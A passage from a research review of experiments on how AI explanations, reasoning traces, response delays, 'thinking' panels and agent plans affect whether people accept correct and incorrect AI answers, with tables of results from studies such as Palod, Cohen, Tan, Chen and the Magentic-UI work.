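An ordinary explanation gives reasons to accept the answer, but Palod and colleagues also tested adding reasons to reject it. Their experiment with difficult exam questions had two further groups of 25 people. One read a post-hoc argument that the answer was correct, and the other read arguments for and against it.

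| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

The last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who guessed would average 0, and a perfect judge would score 100. The same paper's precision and recall figures imply acceptance rates that differ from those in the table by about a point (76% and 55% for the full trace, for example), which doesn't affect the comparison.

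Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations improve people's judgement. The first claim fits one-sided explanations fairly well, since people accepted more wrong answers with them than without, but as noted above, it doesn't fit the full trace. The second claim doesn't hold either, since the full trace improved judgement just as much as two-sided explanations did, measured by the difference in the last column.

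The paper's results on false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, support the same conclusion. False trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, followed by one-sided explanations at 43.9%, traces at 41.9% and two-sided explanations at 40.9%. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation.

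They report no significance tests for these results. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the 7-point advantage of two-sided explanations over the answer alone has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the idea is promising but unproven.

One encouraging result is that people who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 57.3% of all answers, so the explanations didn't simply make people more suspicious. People who saw the full trace accepted more answers overall.

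Whether that is better depends on how reliable the assistant is and how much harm a mistake does. If people's acceptance rates stayed the same for an assistant that is right 90 times in 100, people shown the full trace would reject about 22 right answers and accept 5 wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, they would reject about 29 right answers and still accept nearly 5 wrong ones. The two-sided version would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

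That could be true of a drug dose, but it is unlikely to be true of converting miles for a walk. Real users would probably accept more answers from a reliable assistant, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, when answers are nearly always right, doubts about them will mostly lead people to reject right answers.

The quality of the opposing argument matters too. In the sample that Palod and colleagues print, the AI has solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer is that someone could misapply a symmetry rule or get a sign wrong, but it doesn't identify any such mistake in the solution. Almost any calculation is open to such warnings. For the Vienna trip, "the hotel may be inconvenient" would be equally unhelpful, whereas the traveller could check "the hotel is an hour from the centre".

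Length may also have contributed. The researchers allowed up to 250 words for each side, so a two-sided explanation could be twice as long as a one-sided one.

People who were unsure of the solution seemed to benefit most from reading both sides. Among those who thought they might solve a problem with more time, 64.0% of judgements were correct with both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. For those who couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 56.7% and 46.7%. People who thought they knew the solution did worse with both sides (61.5%) than with the answer alone (80.0%), although few judgements fell into that category.

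A more selective approach is to show each user only the side of the argument they need. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this with a simulated assistant that helped members of the public answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses. Giving supporting explanations when a person's trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. In ordinary use, an assistant would have to estimate the user's trust without a researcher asking about it.

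Sources give users another way to question an answer. Palod and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on general-knowledge questions in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Both sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. This fits the idea that people need something they can check. Inconsistencies are a questionable safeguard, though, because a more fluent model may show fewer of them without making fewer mistakes.

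### Logic questions and visual puzzles

An explanation can work well on one task and poorly on another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. Two used visual puzzles, which were grids of shapes with one panel missing, and the third used logic questions from the LSAT. Students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

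In the first experiment, 27 students solved puzzles in three stages. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a short text or a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the AI.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
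| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident. Because the same students went through all three stages, this is a clear example of an explanation raising people's confidence in their decisions without making those decisions more accurate.

The second experiment gave 100 other students ten difficult visual puzzles. The AI got six right and four wrong. Students without AI help solved 24.6%, while the groups with help averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores did not differ reliably between students who saw the AI's answer alone, with a text, with a heatmap or with a probability for each option. Students who read a text corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes and those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, but this difference was not quite statistically significant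 (p = 0.055).

In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions, and the AI was again right about six. The results were very different.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
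| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its mistakes, but they still failed to correct over half of the mistakes. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrections and for overall accuracy, so one is probably a copying error. The 24-percentage-point improvement in accuracy is large even for groups of 20.

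The probabilities likely failed because the model often gave very high ones to its wrong answers. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out, so they gave students more information about when to doubt the AI.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal tasks. A reader can compare an explanation of an argument directly with the argument, but has to translate "the shape rotates and loses a side" back into a picture. The written paths in the maze experiments had the same drawback. This is plausible, but the reason could also be that a better model wrote better explanations, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the text explanations for the visual puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT.

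The LSAT result also seems to contradict the larger experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which reasoning summaries did not help people with similar questions. Differences between the comparison groups may explain much of this apparent contradiction. In the Fernandes experiment, people without summaries could still question the AI in a chat window, and they did better than the AI alone. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students without an explanation saw only the AI's chosen option and did worse than the AI, so an explanation had more room to help.

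The texts also came from different sources. Fernandes and colleagues showed summaries of the model's working, while Cohen and colleagues showed an explanation of why the chosen option was right. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the study by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations had brought no significant gain. These expert explanations improved accuracy far less than ChatGPT-5's explanations did.

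The evidence therefore suggests that a good explanation can help when people would otherwise see only an answer, and that its form has to match what they need to check. It does not show that explanations always help with verbal logic.

### Preferred formats and effective formats

The students in Lim and colleagues' study gave the planned solution the most votes, although it was among the worst formats for locating errors. The researchers treat this as a conflict between preference and performance. The conflict is weak, because planned solutions got 13 votes and plain steps got 11, so plain steps would have won if two students had switched.

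The same students also answered narrower questions, and those answers are more informative.

| Question | Plain steps | Plan, then solution | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which format made the solution clearest? | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| Which made wrong steps easiest to detect? | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| Which made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong? | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Which gave you most confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning? | 4 | 16 | 15 |

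Few students chose the planned solution when asked about finding mistakes, but many chose it when asked about feeling confident. They seem to have had a fair idea of which formats exposed errors, so a survey that asks only which format people prefer may miss what they know about its weaknesses.

Even the narrower answers are an imperfect guide. Sub-questions got the most votes for showing where reasoning went wrong, and students located errors well in that format, but they also reported errors in 5 of 24 correct solutions. Readers may look for a fault in each question when reasoning is split up this way.

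Palod and colleagues found a clearer gap when they asked people, after each answer, whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full traces. But only the traces came from the process that produced the answer. A separate model wrote the one-sided explanations after the fact.

The accuracy of people's judgements also depended on whether they found the text helpful.

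| Display | Correct judgements when people found it helpful | Correct judgements when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 64.0% | 50.9% |
| Summary | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Full trace | 55.8% | 66.7% |

People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. They judged whether answers were correct only slightly better than chance when they found the trace helpful, and more accurately when they didn't. A confusing trace may be a useful warning, since a model may write more confused reasoning when a problem is hard for it. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

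Users sometimes prefer the format that helps them most. On the LSAT questions, students gave the AI's explanations the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, and those explanations also helped them most. On the visual puzzles, probabilities received the highest ratings and had the best average accuracy, though the difference in accuracy was not reliable.

For a request with a few steps that the user can check, such as a hotel bill, the evidence best supports showing plain steps. If the user can't check the steps, as with a difficult exam problem, giving arguments on both sides or links to sources is more promising than giving a longer argument for the answer, especially when a mistake would be serious.

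These experiments don't show what happens when the reasoning gets long. A useful test would plant the same wrong date in a five-step and a fifty-step plan for Vienna, and show each plan as plain steps, under a short outline, or as a summary with sections that readers can expand. If the outline helped readers find the error only in the fifty-step plan, that would be a reason to match the form of the reasoning, as well as the amount, to the complexity of the request.

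## Experiments on waiting time and thinking displays

An assistant that reasons before it answers usually makes the user wait, and many assistants show a "thinking" panel during the wait. Both the wait and the panel can make an answer seem more careful even if it is no better. Some of the trust people gain from seeing reasoning may therefore come from the impression of effort rather than from what they read.

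### Effort as a sign of quality

When people find it hard to judge how good something is, they often go by how much work seems to have gone into it. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. In 2004, Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt gave people a poem and said it had taken either 4 or 18 hours to write. According to Big Think, people who heard the longer time rated the poem more highly and thought it was worth more money. In a second experiment, people compared two paintings by the same artist and gave the higher rating to whichever had supposedly taken 18 hours. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003), the effect was strongest when people had few other ways to judge quality.

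Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) later repeated both experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. They confirmed the painting result, but did not find the poem result in their first attempt and got mixed results for it in their second. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that the effect also depends on what people believe about art. They reminded some participants of the idea that good art takes effort and others of the idea that it takes talent, and the two groups drew different conclusions from the same information about effort.

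### Visible work on travel and dating websites

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, applied the idea to automated services. They built a simulated travel website on which everyone searched for the same flights and got the same results. Some of the 266 participants got them immediately, while others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. During the wait, they saw either a plain progress bar or one with a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found.

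People who could see the work valued the service more, averaging 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for people who saw only the plain bar. Longer waits tended to lower the ratings in both groups, so people were crediting the visible work rather than the waiting time.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant website and a slow one, then chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds.

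In another experiment, people were told that the site was searching either 3 or 36 other sites. They noticed the difference in the amount of work, but it had no reliable effect on how much they valued the service.

Showing the work could also backfire. Buell and Norton had 280 people use an invented dating site that showed each of them one "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photo. The table shows how highly people rated the site's value, out of 7.

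| What people saw before the match | Attractive photo | Unattractive photo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the match appeared at once | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| A progress bar for 15 seconds | 3.05 | 3.23 |
| The search in progress for 15 seconds | 4.06 | 2.47 |

For attractive photos, the improvement over the instant site missed statistical significance (p = 0.09), but the drop for unattractive photos was significant. A service that appears to work hard and still produces a poor result seems less capable than one that produces the same result instantly.

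### Answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested waiting without any display of work. Its 240 participants used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Depending on their group, they saw only a pulsing cursor for about 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. The assistant then wrote at the same speed for everyone.

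Half the participants did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan or the missing middle of an article. The other half did advice tasks, such as helping a colleague who struggled to focus at home. This split compares types of task rather than levels of complexity.

People rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. The 2-second answers scored reliably lower than the other two. For usefulness, the only reliable difference was between 2 seconds (6.19) and 9 seconds (6.44), although the abstract implies that the 2-second answers were also rated less useful than the 20-second ones.

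These effects are small. Each reliable difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, and Tan and colleagues attribute 3.7% of the variation in thoughtfulness and 3.2% of the variation in usefulness to the delay. They also tested seven ratings of quality, which made a chance difference more likely. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by seven gives a stricter one of about 0.007. The difference in thoughtfulness is right at that threshold (p = 0.007), but the difference in usefulness does not meet it (p = 0.028). The delay had no reliable effect on the other five ratings, including trust.

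The effect of the delay didn't differ reliably between creation and advice tasks. People also sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whether they waited 2 seconds or 20.

Of the 140 people who noticed and commented on a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference, and about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

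### The same text, streamed or shown at once

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that seeing an answer appear matters more than how long it takes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model received a prompt it had already answered, the site chose at random between generating a new answer and reusing a stored one to save money. A new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it (streaming) and typically took 4.3 seconds, while a stored one typically took 0.3 seconds.

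For 265 stored texts, the researchers could compare votes on the same words shown at both speeds. Leaving out ties, a text won 57% of its votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Voters were also 12 percentage points more likely to call the fast version superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Part of the gap came from the contrast with the other answer, which was often still appearing. But stored answers also got fewer thumbs-up when both answers were stored.

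Chen, Zhu and Zheng used busy days at the model providers to estimate the effect of slower answers in 324,029 conversations. Doubling the time an answer took to stream didn't clearly improve its chance of winning, with an estimated change between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. It also made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%, with most of the loss after the longest waits.

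That seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues, who found no change in behaviour. But their participants had to finish three tasks to complete the study, whereas visitors to a website can leave. The delays also differed, since Tan and colleagues varied the wait before the first word, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the time until the last word.

### Five seconds of "thinking"

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested different messages in a thinking panel. They asked 234 people to describe two problems to a chatbot, one about a habit they wanted to improve and one about a difficult feeling. The chatbot replied to each with a short suggestion. Before the suggestion, one group saw a panel for five seconds with a supportive message, such as an aim to give the user a safe environment. A second group saw a panel with a promise of expert guidance based on evidence,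 and a third group saw no panel.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the panel text, a sentence or two about the chatbot's values. They then used a separate instruction, the same for all three groups, to produce the advice, so the panel text was neither a reasoning trace nor a reasoning summary.

| Average rating | Supportive panel | Expert panel | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, from 1 to 7 | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
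| Competence, from 1 to 7 | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Emotional responsiveness, from 0 to 100 | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust, from 0 to 100 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

The supportive panel made the chatbot seem warmer than no panel did, and the expert panel raised understanding and trust. The differences in perceived competence could easily be due to chance, although people who saw the expert panel often wrote in their comments that the chatbot was competent.

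Only the two groups with a panel had the five-second display, so comparing them with the third group can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the pause. However, the two panels lasted equally long and the supportive one still scored reliably higher for emotional responsiveness, so at least that difference must come from the words.

Both panels led some people to expect better advice than they got. One participant expected a strategic, personal response from the expert panel and got a basic one. "The effort displayed did not match the outcome," this person wrote. Another said the supportive panel had led them to expect a much more empathetic answer. These comments resemble the ratings of the dating site after a poor match and suggest that a display can make an ordinary answer seem worse by raising expectations.

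Some people also found the tone wrong for their problem. One person who had asked about a habit said the subject didn't call for deep emotional support. Others, when discussing their feelings, found the expert panel cold. But the ratings showed no reliable sign that a panel's effect depended on the kind of problem.

### Matching the wait to the request

People may take a long wait as a sign of care or of difficulty, depending on how hard they think the request is for the assistant. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined that they had to predict students' success or a product's sales, and that a colleague or an algorithm had given them a prediction quickly or slowly (for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause").

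People thought slow predictions were more accurate than quick ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm. Both effects were small. In a later study with sports predictions and real incentives, people were more willing to rely on an algorithm's quick predictions than on its slow ones. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought prediction was hard for people and easy for algorithms. Efendić and colleagues connect this to a 2014 study by Kupor and colleagues, in which people thought more highly of decisions that had taken more thought, but only when the decisions were difficult.

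If the same is true of AI assistants, a 20-second thinking panel before the conversion "19.3 km" might suggest either unusual care or trouble with multiplication. A full itinerary for Vienna that appears in half a second might look careless. Any of these impressions could be wrong, because both quick and slow answers can be correct or incorrect.

This would also explain why a longer wait helped in Tan and colleagues' experiment but hurt in Efendić and colleagues' experiment. People may think writing and giving advice are harder for a machine than calculating a forecast. But neither experiment tested this explanation, and people's ideas about what is hard for an AI are probably changing quickly.

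The French votes only partly support the idea of matching. Many of the repeated prompts were as simple as asking for the capital of France, so an instant answer should have looked normal. Yet showing a stored answer at once lowered its chance of winning by 19 percentage points when the two answers were short, compared with 48 points when they were long. The larger penalty for long answers fits the idea, but the figure for short answers is very uncertain (roughly 0 to 39 points), and a separate test found no reliable link between length and the penalty.

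None of these experiments varied both the wait and the complexity of the request. A direct test could have an assistant convert a distance or plan a trip, respond after either 2 or 20 seconds, and give some wrong answers. Researchers could then measure whether people accept more wrong itineraries after the longer wait, which ratings of thoughtfulness don't measure.

### Artificial delay and honest progress cues

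If a pause makes answers seem more thoughtful, a company could add one on purpose. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

The main objection to artificial delays is that they mislead users, who can see how long an answer takes but not how much of that time the model needed. Tan and colleagues borrow the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation or slow pacing that imitates thought. They worry that people who know little about a subject will be most likely to trust a slow answer too much. The delay also wastes time, which could be dangerous in a medical emergency.

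The best argument for delay is that a pause can give people time to think. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect and rely less on AI. In their own experiment, though, only five people said they had used the wait productively, for example to reread the instructions. An assistant can also be open about a pause meant to help the user. Before it books the Vienna trip, it could say that it is waiting for the traveller to check the dates. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing tools might deliberately slow the tools' answers, but argue that users should be able to see or control any delay meant to influence them.

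The French website shows that the line between a misleading display and a helpful one isn't always clear. Its developers had meant to display stored answers in small pieces, to imitate an answer being written, but a software fault cut the pauses short. The imitation would have hidden that the model was doing no new work. But gradual text may be easier to follow. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which people rated text highest when it appeared slightly faster than they could read. A company could choose that speed for comfort and still label the answer as stored.

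A progress cue is honest if it reports work that is happening and disappears when the work is done. The car assistant's spoken updates are an example, and people preferred them to silence. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (Buell, Kim and Tsay, 2017) found that letting customers and staff see each other in restaurants and other food services contributed to a 22.2% rise in the quality customers reported. Part of that gain came from better service, because the staff felt more appreciated, but a language model's answers won't improve when someone watches a progress display.

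The assistant can simply answer a unit conversion request because there is no wait to explain. For the Vienna trip, the message "searching trains for Saturday 14 June" is more useful than "thinking carefully about your trip" because it explains the wait and lets a traveller who wanted to leave on Friday correct the date before the assistant books anything.

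## Studies of plans shown before and during an agent's work

Plans seem well suited to complex requests because the user can correct them before the agent books or deletes anything, whereas the agent may already have acted by the time anyone has read its reasoning trace. But in the largest experiment so far, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones, and their edits sometimes made good plans worse. Showing people the choices an agent made without asking them looks more promising, though it requires time and effort from them.

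### From proposal to interruption

Suppose the agent proposes its five-step plan for the weekend in Vienna. The user edits the list, perhaps to rule out night trains, and approves it. The agent then carries out each step through specific actions, such as searching for trains on 14 June. While it works, the user can interrupt, or the agent can stop and ask a question.

The user can catch different mistakes before and during the agent's work. The plan shows whether the agent has understood the request, but it doesn't yet include fares or hotel names. A wrong date appears only when the agent starts searching, and an excessive total only when it has chosen a train and a hotel. A user who approves the plan and then leaves has checked only whether the agent understood the request.

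Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent called Magentic-UI. Users can edit its plan, watch it use a web browser and take over the browser themselves. It also asks for approval before any action it can't reverse.

Ghosh and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in their plans: missing steps, unnecessary steps, wrong steps and steps in the wrong order. In the Vienna plan, booking before checking the total would be an example of steps in the wrong order. The user can see that fault in the list, unlike a missing step.

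Some systems also let users ask questions about a plan. In an example from *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner and learns that this would mean cancelling the children's sports match. But in a pilot study, people without expertise often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had the system suggest some.

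### Six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people do better when they take part in this cycle. Each of their 248 participants used an agent for six tasks in a simulation, so nobody could lose real money. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models in current assistants.

About half the participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The rest had to use it as it was. About half of each group supervised the execution. The agent showed them each action before carrying it out, and they could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. For everyone else, the agent carried out the plan alone. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

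The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole request in full detail. They also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower.

| Task | Perceived risk | Score of the agent's plan | Average score in the two groups that could edit | Calibrated trust across the four groups |
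|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | High | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| Pay a credit card bill | High | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Book a television repair | High | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Set and change an alarm | Low | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Book return flights | Low | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Plan a week in Japan | Low | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

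Averaged over the six tasks, calibrated trust was 0.51 in the group that could neither edit nor supervise and 0.50 in the other three. Since half of the agent's plans were flawed, a person who trusted every plan would score 0.50. The participants came close to doing that. In the group with no control, an average of 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones.

The measure is a little unfair to participants, because a plan with a low score could still work. In the same group, 79% trusted the plan for the credit card bill. Their trust was counted as a mistake, even though the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time.

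The currency trades are a clearer case of misplaced trust. The agent's plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 89% and 80% of people trusted it, even though it never worked. The tutorial had explained this limit, but the plan would have looked complete to anyone who had forgotten it, because it included both trades.

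### What editing and supervising achieved

Editing raised the faulty currency plan's score slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.35, but lowered the scores of all three perfect plans. Editing was optional, yet 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan, perhaps because they had been taught how and earned a bonus of 5 pence for each high-quality plan.

The next table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

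| | Agent works alone | User supervises each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan as the agent wrote it | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

On average, people who could both edit and supervise did best, and people who could only edit did worst, since they could not fix mistakes they had introduced into the plan. None of these differences was statistically reliable, so the experiment gives little reason to think that either kind of involvement helps in general.

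User involvement did make a difference on particular tasks. Editing the plan raised the success rate for the currency trades from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other. When the agent set the alarm alone, it succeeded 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% with a plan the user could edit. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, though most of the people supervising still let the wrong itinerary through.

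The agent also got about a third of results wrong when it had a plan that scored 5. In nearly all of these failures, the agent got a detail of an action wrong, such as a date or an amount, or tried an action that the system couldn't carry out. Approving the plan doesn't prevent these errors.

Whether letting people edit plans improves results depends on how often the plans are flawed. Among the people who supervised, those who could also edit got about 9 percentage points more correct results on tasks with flawed plans and 3 points fewer on tasks with sound ones. With equal numbers of each, the net gain is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 3 = 3 points. If only one plan in ten were flawed, the same rates would give a net change of 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.8 points. Most of these differences could be due to chance, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that letting people edit every plan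 becomes less useful as agents get better at planning.

The experiment can't show whether people check plans more carefully when the stakes are high. The three tasks that people saw as risky were also the three with flawed plans, so the effects of risk and plan quality can't be separated. Complexity also overlapped with plan quality, because two of the three tasks that the researchers classed as complex had flawed plans, compared with one of the three they classed as simple.

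People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, more frustration and less confidence in the plans than people who couldn't edit them. Their general trust in the agent, measured by questionnaire, did not change reliably. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed", and another had mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

### Choices the user never specified

An agent can follow a sound plan correctly and still produce a result that is wrong for the user. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of taking 50 children and six adults to an aquarium. The agent returns a correct price for state residents. The teacher checks it against the website, buys the tickets and then has to pay a surcharge at the door, because not all the children live in the state. The request didn't mention residency,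 and the teacher had no reason to think of it.

A complex request contains so many such choices that it would be exhausting if the agent asked about each one in advance. The University of Washington researchers instead tried letting the agent finish and then showing what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

The study tested the idea on data analysis, where two competent analysts can get different results from the same data. For each of two research questions, it used nine defensible analyses, with results that ranged from negative to positive. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics, gave an estimate, saw one or more of the analyses, and then gave a new estimate. For one question, they saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine.

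The researchers measured deference to an extreme result with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 30 and moves to 25 has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the result, so their weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. A person who ignores the result scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

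Seeing several analyses lowered the weight of advice by about 0.28 (credible interval 0.15 to 0.41). The person in the example would move to about 19 instead of 25. Final estimates also tended to be closer to the middle of the nine results. People gave less weight to one answer once they knew that others were equally defensible. This isn't strictly a reduction in overreliance, because the single result was not wrong.

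They seldom thought of the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis.

However, people spent about 138 seconds longer on several analyses than on one, and they found the material and the display more demanding. Two-thirds still preferred seeing several. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three, which suggests that an agent could show only the lowest, middle and highest results. For the aquarium, two prices would be enough, one for residents and one for visitors.

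The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The single analysis was always an extreme one, which is the worst case for showing only one result. The researchers also excluded some outliers, which they had not planned to do. Human experts chose the alternatives, whereas an agent that generated its own might leave out the one that matters to the user.

### Notices while the agent works

The user can also learn about such choices while there is still time to change them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, began with interviews of 12 people, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes worked, as when one person saw that it was looking in the wrong folder, but mostly they couldn't follow the trace. One person said "I basically trust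 it" about an agent whose work they couldn't evaluate.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A second model reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions that the user's request left open. For example, if the agent is building an app that organizes shared meals, Sidecar might point out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Sidecar also suggests ideas and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

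Sixteen employees of a large technology company used an agent once with Sidecar and once without. Half built small web tools and half made short videos. The table gives their median ratings out of 7.

| Statement or feeling rated | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| My attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| I made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
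| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Median waits were similar, at 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without it. But with Sidecar, people spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it.

Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realized they wanted something else, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

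These accounts are encouraging, but Pu and colleagues did not measure deference. They did not count how many unwanted decisions people accepted or judge whether the finished work was better. Sidecar also combined a chat, a list of decisions and suggestions, so the ratings can't show which of them helped. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code, which could be a problem if the second model misses something.

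Notices also have to be about something the user can judge. A designer who didn't write code found warnings about an algorithm irrelevant because she had deliberately left that to the agent. She would have liked to know where it got the spacing and font. Another participant complained about getting new suggestions while still thinking about the previous ones.

### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

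People can watch an agent closely and still miss its mistakes. In the first of three small studies of Magentic-UI, 12 people asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, watch the browser and read a description of every action. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent failed to find the youth price and made an estimate, which only three of the users noticed. Only two people noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

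In the second study, 12 people judged answers that the agent had already produced. They saw one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text linked to screenshots, or a checklist of the requirements it had met and the assumptions it had made.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 39% | 92% |
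| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different questions, so the comparison is rough, and the participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that its steps "seem logical". A flowchart makes a sensible sequence of steps easy to see, but the mistake may be in a single price that the agent read from the wrong page.

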